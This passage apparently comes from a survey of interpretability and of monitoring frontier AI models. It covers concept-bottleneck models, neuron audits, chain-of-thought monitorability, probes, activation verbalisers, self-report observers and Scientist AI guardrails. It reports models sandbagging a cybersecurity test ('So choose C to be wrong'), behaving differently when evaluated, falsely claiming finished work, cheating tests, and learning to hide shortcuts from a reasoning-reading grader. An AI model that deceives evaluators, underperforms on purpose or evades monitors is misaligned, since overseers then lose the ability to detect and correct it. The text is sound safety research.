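On benchmarks, Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept module from the effect of less training. Guide Labs therefore also trained smaller models with and without the module, and reports that it worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The largest runs without the module used about 1/760 of Steerling's computation, so the claim is an extrapolation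 at 8 billion parameters. Steerling's prediction error was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller runs.

The largest model from any of these projects has eight billion parameters, while the largest open models have trillions. The concept module should add relatively few parameters to a larger model, since it makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's.

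### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept's name can be misleading even when its contribution to a model's output is calculated exactly. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. If a lender's model used such a variable to refuse a loan, the reasons given would list sports with its correct contribution, but nobody would learn from them that gender had played a part.

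Guide Labs tries to prevent this by replacing the model's own concept values with the true labels during part of training, so that later steps learn to rely on the labelled meaning. It also penalises overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. But the penalty detects only linear relationships, as does the small classifier that Sun and colleagues used, so both could miss a nonlinear trace of a concept.

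Information can also reach the output without passing through any named concept. Guide Labs measures how much of the output passes through the concept module and finds that the share rises with scale, but the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. A model could therefore score close to 100% even if unnamed concepts accounted for most of its output.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this objection, because every concept's contribution enters the sum that produces the output. But that sum is only the last step. Billions of parameters determine how strongly "Risk and Danger" applies to a question about savings, and nobody can follow that calculation. This is again the problem of opaque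 inputs. Guide Labs does not claim that the whole model is understandable.

### Were ordinary neurons readable all along?

Researchers build interpretable language models partly because the neurons of ordinary networks seemed to make no sense. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, *superposition*, was that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. On this view, people can't study the network directly and must first train a second network to separate the concepts.

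In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that this was largely a mistake. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

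Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models, and thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on judgement. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor has to decide whether to count these as one concept or several.

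In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description such as "mentions Colorado" would rule out most random text even if it missed half of what the neuron does. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. They also report that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions.

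When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by how strongly it fires, to the list of numbers representing the token. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines how that pattern affects the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

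Shone and Dunlap translated such patterns into words with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens measures how small changes at a layer affect what the model goes on to write, and averages the result over many texts to get one fixed translation for the layer. Shone and Dunlap also tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

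The translation is imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. The 1% is also a narrower measure than Cammarata's 90%, because it concerns what a neuron adds to the output and gives little information about how many situations activate it.

If these findings hold up, they weaken one reason for building language models designed to be interpretable. Guide Labs presents its concept module as a way to avoid superposition, but there is less superposition to avoid if neurons in ordinary models already have clear functions.

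### Why readable neurons do not make a readable model

A person can check an additive model because it has few terms and its output is their sum. A language model has neither property, even if every neuron is labeled perfectly.

The number of neurons is the more obvious problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to produce one token if its error may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Reading one label a second, a person would need 79 hours to get through the neurons behind a single token from the largest model. For the open model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the share rises from 7.8% of its active neurons to about 18% when the count includes a part of the network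 that they had left untouched.

People rarely need every neuron to answer one specific question about a model. As inneratom-ai points out, researchers at Transluce had already shown in 2025 that small, faithful circuits can be built from the neurons of ordinary models. But someone has to think of the question first, and the pneumonia researchers worried about errors they had not thought to look for.

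Labels also leave out how the neurons work together. In the bracket circuit, "detects opening brackets" is a correct label, but a reader couldn't predict from it that long lists will cause errors, which come from the averaging step. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar difficulty with features, the units that a second network extracts from a model. A question about the colour of grass activates several features that all appear to mean "green", yet they affect the model's behaviour differently.

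Information passes between neurons through the lists of numbers attached to each token, and those lists may mix concepts together even if the neurons do not. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that the compression happens in these lists, because they have to carry far more concepts than they have numbers. The neuron studies also do not explain attention, which was decisive in both of the circuits above.

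In a model with a million neurons, the 3% that nobody understands would be 30,000 neurons, and an unusual or harmful behaviour could depend on a few of them. The labelled neurons are already of some use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in modified models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose.

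A dense model with labelled neurons is still a black box with an explanation method attached. AI agents write the labels after training, and a wrong label doesn't change what the model does. Labelled neurons have one advantage over LIME's weights, which belong to a separate model fitted to the black box's outputs. The neurons are part of the original model's calculation, so anyone with access to the model can switch one off and see whether the output changes as its label implies.

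## Monitoring frontier models

Under Rudin's rule, a buyer should choose the interpretable model when it is as accurate as the black box. No interpretable model yet matches frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The sparse and concept-based language models that researchers have built so far are much smaller and weaker. Anyone who wants a frontier model's abilities has to accept a black box and add tools to explain or monitor it.

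### What carries over from the older debate

London's rule, that a model should do only the tasks it has passed tests for, is even harder to apply to frontier models than to language models in hospitals. A frontier model working as an agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal that no one has tested it on.

A frontier model's worst errors are also too rare to measure by random sampling. A haemorrhage detector misses bleeds often enough for a hospital to measure the rate, but a frontier model would be alarming even if it sabotaged only one coding task in a million. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about three million random transcripts and find no sabotage, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes per transcript.

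Even a large test may mislead, because a model can behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of the evaluation company Apollo Research and OpenAI, report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected results. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't detect that it is being tested.

Training can also make a model harder to monitor. Developers train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the grader penalises the signs of misbehaviour that a monitor looks for, the model can learn to stop showing them while continuing to misbehave.

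Two objections from the older debate still apply in full. An explanation may not match what the model computes, and a monitor may share the model's errors. How serious these objections are depends on whether the monitor reads the model's inputs and outputs, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its activations (the numbers it computes internally).

### Inputs and outputs

The simplest monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript, which contains the user's request, the primary model's replies and any actions it took, such as running commands on a computer. The monitor answers a question like "did the assistant lie?" with a probability. It needs only the transcript, so it works on any model, including one whose owner discloses nothing else about it.

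*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) measured how well GLM-5.3 could monitor Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model. The monitor's average AUC was 0.828 across five tests, which covered lying, cheating on coding tasks and giving in to the user's opinion.

The main weakness is that a transcript may contain no trace of the problem. In one test case, a user describes someone who didn't tip when collecting food, says this person was in the wrong, and asks what the model thinks. The model answers "Yes". When the researchers left out the user's opinion, the model answered "No" in 14 of 15 tries, so the opinion evidently changed the answer. But a monitor that reads only "Yes" has to guess this from how such models usually behave.

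### Written reasoning

Most frontier models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text too. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The position paper's 41 signatories include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which rarely publish together.

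Written reasoning is useful for monitoring a language model because the model can do only so much computation before it produces each word. On a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of the calculation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists ways this could be lost, such as changing what training rewards or moving the reasoning from text into activations. To track monitorability with little effort, it proposes having another language model rate whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text covers the steps that lead to the answer.

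In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a more direct measurement in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. This is a different requirement from faithfulness, since perfectly faithful reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that cannot read French. Reasoning can also leave out most of the calculation and still be good enough, if it reveals the cheating. Rudin's argument that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere is a weaker objection to this kind of monitoring, because the monitor needs only one fact from the reasoning.

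Their score is

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity.

A perfect monitor scores 1, random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. Unlike positive predictive value, the score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so it allows fair comparison of models that misbehave at different rates.

To use the score, the researchers need to know what really happened in each case. They have three ways to find out:

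- They change something in the prompt, see whether the model's answers change, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model.
- They set problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. A model that correctly calculates the speed of a short-lived particle, for example, almost certainly used one of three results from relativity, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning.
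- They set impossible tasks, such as a program that must run faster than any program could. If the tests pass, the model cheated.

With the first method, nobody can tell which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks option D on 25% of questions, and on 85% when the prompt hints that D is right. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers to hinted questions, or 71%. The researchers therefore give the monitor a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of those answers.

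Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that read only the actions and final answers, and those that read everything generally did best. In one test, a model was told that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. Its reasoning included the words "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Without that reasoning, the answer C would have looked like an honest mistake.

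Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can often replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is about as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. Guan and colleagues call this extra cost a "monitorability tax". A buyer can therefore still apply Rudin's rule by choosing whichever of two equally capable systems is easier to monitor.

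Written reasoning is least useful for monitoring when the bad behaviour needs no thought. In some of the tests, the model's tools failed, and it could misbehave simply by claiming that it had finished the job. Guan and colleagues found cases in these tests where the reasoning showed no sign of the lie.

Outsiders often can't read a model's full reasoning. The study left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because their developers show customers only summaries. This secrecy makes the reasoning a black box to customers. OpenAI has since released most of its test data and the code for its score, as *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Other developers can run the tests on their own models, but an independent auditor still needs access to the full reasoning.

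### Monitorability fell in 2026

The December study found that more reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the frontier models of the time. Nine months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that monitorability had declined. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which found lower monitorability at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see everything. Longer reasoning would therefore not fully make up for the decline.

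Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model that cannot follow instructions about how to write its reasoning probably cannot keep a subject out of it either. According to the trade-news site Forkast, the score for this kind of control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

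Capability may not be the only cause. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has even more control than Astra. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test did not yet exist. Forkast also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that passes a model's activations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces text. OpenAI's safety overview does not mention this design. If the report is right, some of the reasoning has moved into activations, one of the changes researchers had warned about.

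Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. Weaker monitoring makes it harder to establish that they are safer. On a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that Astra misbehaved only 25% less. OpenAI also reports better results for Astra on separate alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone do not show how large it is.

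Monitors that read a model's written reasoning, like other monitors, work less well against deliberate attempts to evade them. OpenAI found most of its evidence of evasion in tests in which Astra was told to avoid detection, and it concludes that developers also need auditing methods that don't rely on written reasoning.

### Google's training accident

Reinforcement learning can unintentionally make a model harder to monitor. Google disclosed such an accident in October 2026, alongside Dragan and Popa's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, the grader had access to the model's written reasoning and penalised the model for taking shortcuts, such as tricking a test instead of solving the problem. The figures for this accident come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),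 in a passage that Cheng quotes.

Suppose two answers use the same shortcut and only one mentions it in the reasoning. The grader marks down the one that mentions it, so training makes answers that leave it out more likely. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive.

Over the run, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise in signs means 26% more shortcuts, the numbers work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

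| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Tracking only the model's vocabulary would have suggested that cheating had more than halved. A monitor that relied on open mentions could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

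This was one small run, but a comparison supports it. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Guan and colleagues also penalised written reasoning on purpose, and their tests detected the resulting loss of monitorability. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A developer that follows this policy loses one way to correct bad reasoning directly but keeps a signal it can use to find bad behaviour.

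### Probes

Some monitors use a model's activations instead of the text it writes. The simplest kind is a *probe*. A developer runs the model on labelled examples, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and ordinary programming questions, and saves the activations for each. The developer then fits a logistic regression that uses the activations to estimate the probability that a request is for help with an attack. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas a second language model used as a monitor has to process the entire transcript.

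Google uses probes on Gemini to detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, found that existing probe designs worked poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones, and developed designs that handle long inputs better. As with other monitors moved to a new setting, the fix requires examples from the intended use.

A probe has the same form as one of the oldest interpretable models, but a reader learns little from its weights because its inputs are opaque. It detects whatever separates the two groups of training examples. If the dishonest examples happened to be mostly about money, a probe for lying might partly detect money. Testing it on more examples from the same collection would not reveal the error, as with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain certain information,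 which the model may not have used to reach its answer.

Activations can help a monitor catch a lie, because the model may represent the truth internally while writing something else. They are less useful for catching an honest mistake. If a language model learned from hospital records that asthma protects people from pneumonia, its activations might not contain any sign that the belief is false.

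### Putting activations into words

Each probe tests for one property chosen in advance, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. An *activation oracle* is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its input is a question and some of that model's activations, and its output is a written answer.

The November study tested an oracle on Qwen. Before Qwen had written anything, the oracle answered multiple-choice questions about what Qwen's reply would say and how it would begin. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3, which saw only the user's prompt. The activations therefore contained information about the coming reply that was not obvious from the prompt. But the oracle was worse than GLM-5.3 at recognising misbehaviour, with an average AUC of 0.796 compared with 0.828.

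A *natural language autoencoder*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, does not need a question. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes its two parts. A verbalizer turns a list of activations *h* into a short text *z*, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a list of numbers, r(z). Training makes the average of

‖h − r(z)‖²

as small as possible, so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activations. Nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand, and the text may therefore mention something that the researchers did not expect. Both parts start as copies of the model under study. Training them from there was unstable, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), so the developers first taught them with summaries that Claude had written of the text before each activation.

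These methods bring back the faithfulness problem. A separate model writes the explanation, and the reader cannot check it against a list of several thousand numbers. The training objective resembles the test in which Selbæk and Hammer rebuilt a model's outputs from SHAP curves, but here a false statement can improve the reconstruction. For example, the verbalizer might write "a lawyer is drafting a letter" whenever the text is a formal complaint, even when there is no lawyer. The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the right numbers, and the false explanation would get an excellent score.

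*From Correlation to Cause* reports that the explanations made false claims about the input, and that further training did not reduce the rate. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with standard training, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also gained more unsupported details. Chen's alternative trains the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its text, instead of a single point. In tests on three model families, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

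*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor could pick out the true account of a model's activation. For each of 40 conversations, the monitor compared the true account with eight alternatives, one at a time. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives were true accounts of different activations, but in only 56% to 64% when they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four false claims added. Guessing would give 50%. An auditor could therefore trust such an account to show that a model is processing, say, a question about savings, but would have much less reason to believe a specific claim that the model intends to hide a loss.

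Researchers can check some of an explanation's claims by reading the input, but claims about what influenced the model are harder to check. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests with known answers. The explanations have to reveal knowledge the model does not state, whether a hint misled it, and whether it made something up without saying so. Results improved when the autoencoder read several layers and text positions instead of one. Every result improved early in training, but some got worse with long training. A developer therefore cannot assume that the autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error is the best one for auditing.

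### Models that report on themselves

Another option is to ask the model what it did. Ordinary training gives it little reason to answer accurately, and in one example Qwen falsely said it had run some code and repeated this when the user asked again. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds a separate role, called the observer, to the same model. The observer answers questions about the assistant, and its training rewards only accuracy:

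1. The observer sees a user's prompt and predicts facts about the assistant's reply. The researchers check these against five actual replies.
2. It sees a reply that the assistant gave under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and has to describe the trait.
3. In a later stage, it reasons about harder questions, for instance how likely a certain behaviour would be if one detail of the prompt changed. The researchers again run the assistant to find out.

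This training has a firmer basis than training to reconstruct activations, because people can check every answer against the model's behaviour, as they can with a counterfactual explanation. The table gives the average AUC on the same five tests, none of which the observer had trained on.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
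| GLM-5.3 reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

The observer runs on the assistant's own weights, so it can use the computation behind a reply. To test whether this access mattered, the researchers gave the same training to two larger models from other families, which scored 0.684 and 0.647. Their low scores support the idea that access helps, but GLM-5.3 scored higher than both without this training, so the two models may just have been poor monitors.

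The benefit was smaller when the methods reasoned before answering, with the observer and GLM-5.3 practically tied at 0.823 and 0.822. The researchers did not compare the observer with a monitor of written reasoning, and their test of cheating on coding tasks had only 40 cases.

Even with an AUC of 0.907, a busy service would get many false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for medical and credit models, a threshold that flags 1% of good transcripts would catch about 32% of bad ones, compared with 16% for an AUC of 0.828. If 100 of a million conversations were bad, the observer would catch about 32 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

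An observer that shares the assistant's weights could also be the monitor most likely to share its errors. Training that corrupted the assistant might corrupt the observer too, and the researchers did not test models with hidden goals. They did find that the two roles affect each other. After the observer was trained, simply asking the assistant worked much better, with an AUC of 0.892 instead of 0.776, though the reason is unclear. The researchers advise against rewarding or penalising the assistant based on the observer's reports, since it could learn to evade the observer, much as a model learned from Google's grader to stop mentioning shortcuts.

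### Scientist AI as a guardrail

All these monitors are meant to get reliable information from a model that nobody fully trusts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring that model with a different kind of model, a "Scientist AI" that would not pursue goals or take actions in the world. It would develop theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with honest probabilities. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

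The estimate would average over all the theories that fit the data:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

The asthma case shows why this might help. The pneumonia records fit two theories, that asthma protects patients or that intensive care does. Suppose the first theory predicts a 3% risk of death for an asthma patient sent home, and the second predicts 25%. An ordinary model may learn only the first theory and report 3%. A predictor that weighted the theories equally would report 14%, and a hospital that admits patients whose risk exceeds 5% would admit this one. The second theory would affect the decision even though no record could confirm it. A monitor trained on the same records otherwise lacks this protection.

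However, the average includes only theories that the predictor generates. If none of them involved intensive care, it would output 3% with the same confidence as any other model. Nobody can calculate the average exactly for realistic problems, so a large neural network would have to approximate it. People would then need a way to check that this network is well calibrated, including for disasters that have never happened.

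The proposal also fails to meet the condition for a simple checker, which is that checking must be easier than doing the task. To predict the consequences of a clever agent's plan, the guardrail may have to understand the world about as well as the agent does. Bengio and colleagues expect a predictor without goals to be easier to trust than an agent of similar ability. They may be right, but somebody could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Training on human writing might also give the predictor goals that nobody intended, since a model that predicts people well has to represent how they pursue their goals.

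Setting the threshold is also difficult. Small risks add up when an agent acts often. If a guardrail allowed any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, an agent taking 10,000 actions a day could run a risk of about 1% each day and 63% over 100 days. A much lower threshold would block more harmless actions and require the predictor to distinguish reliably between probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion.
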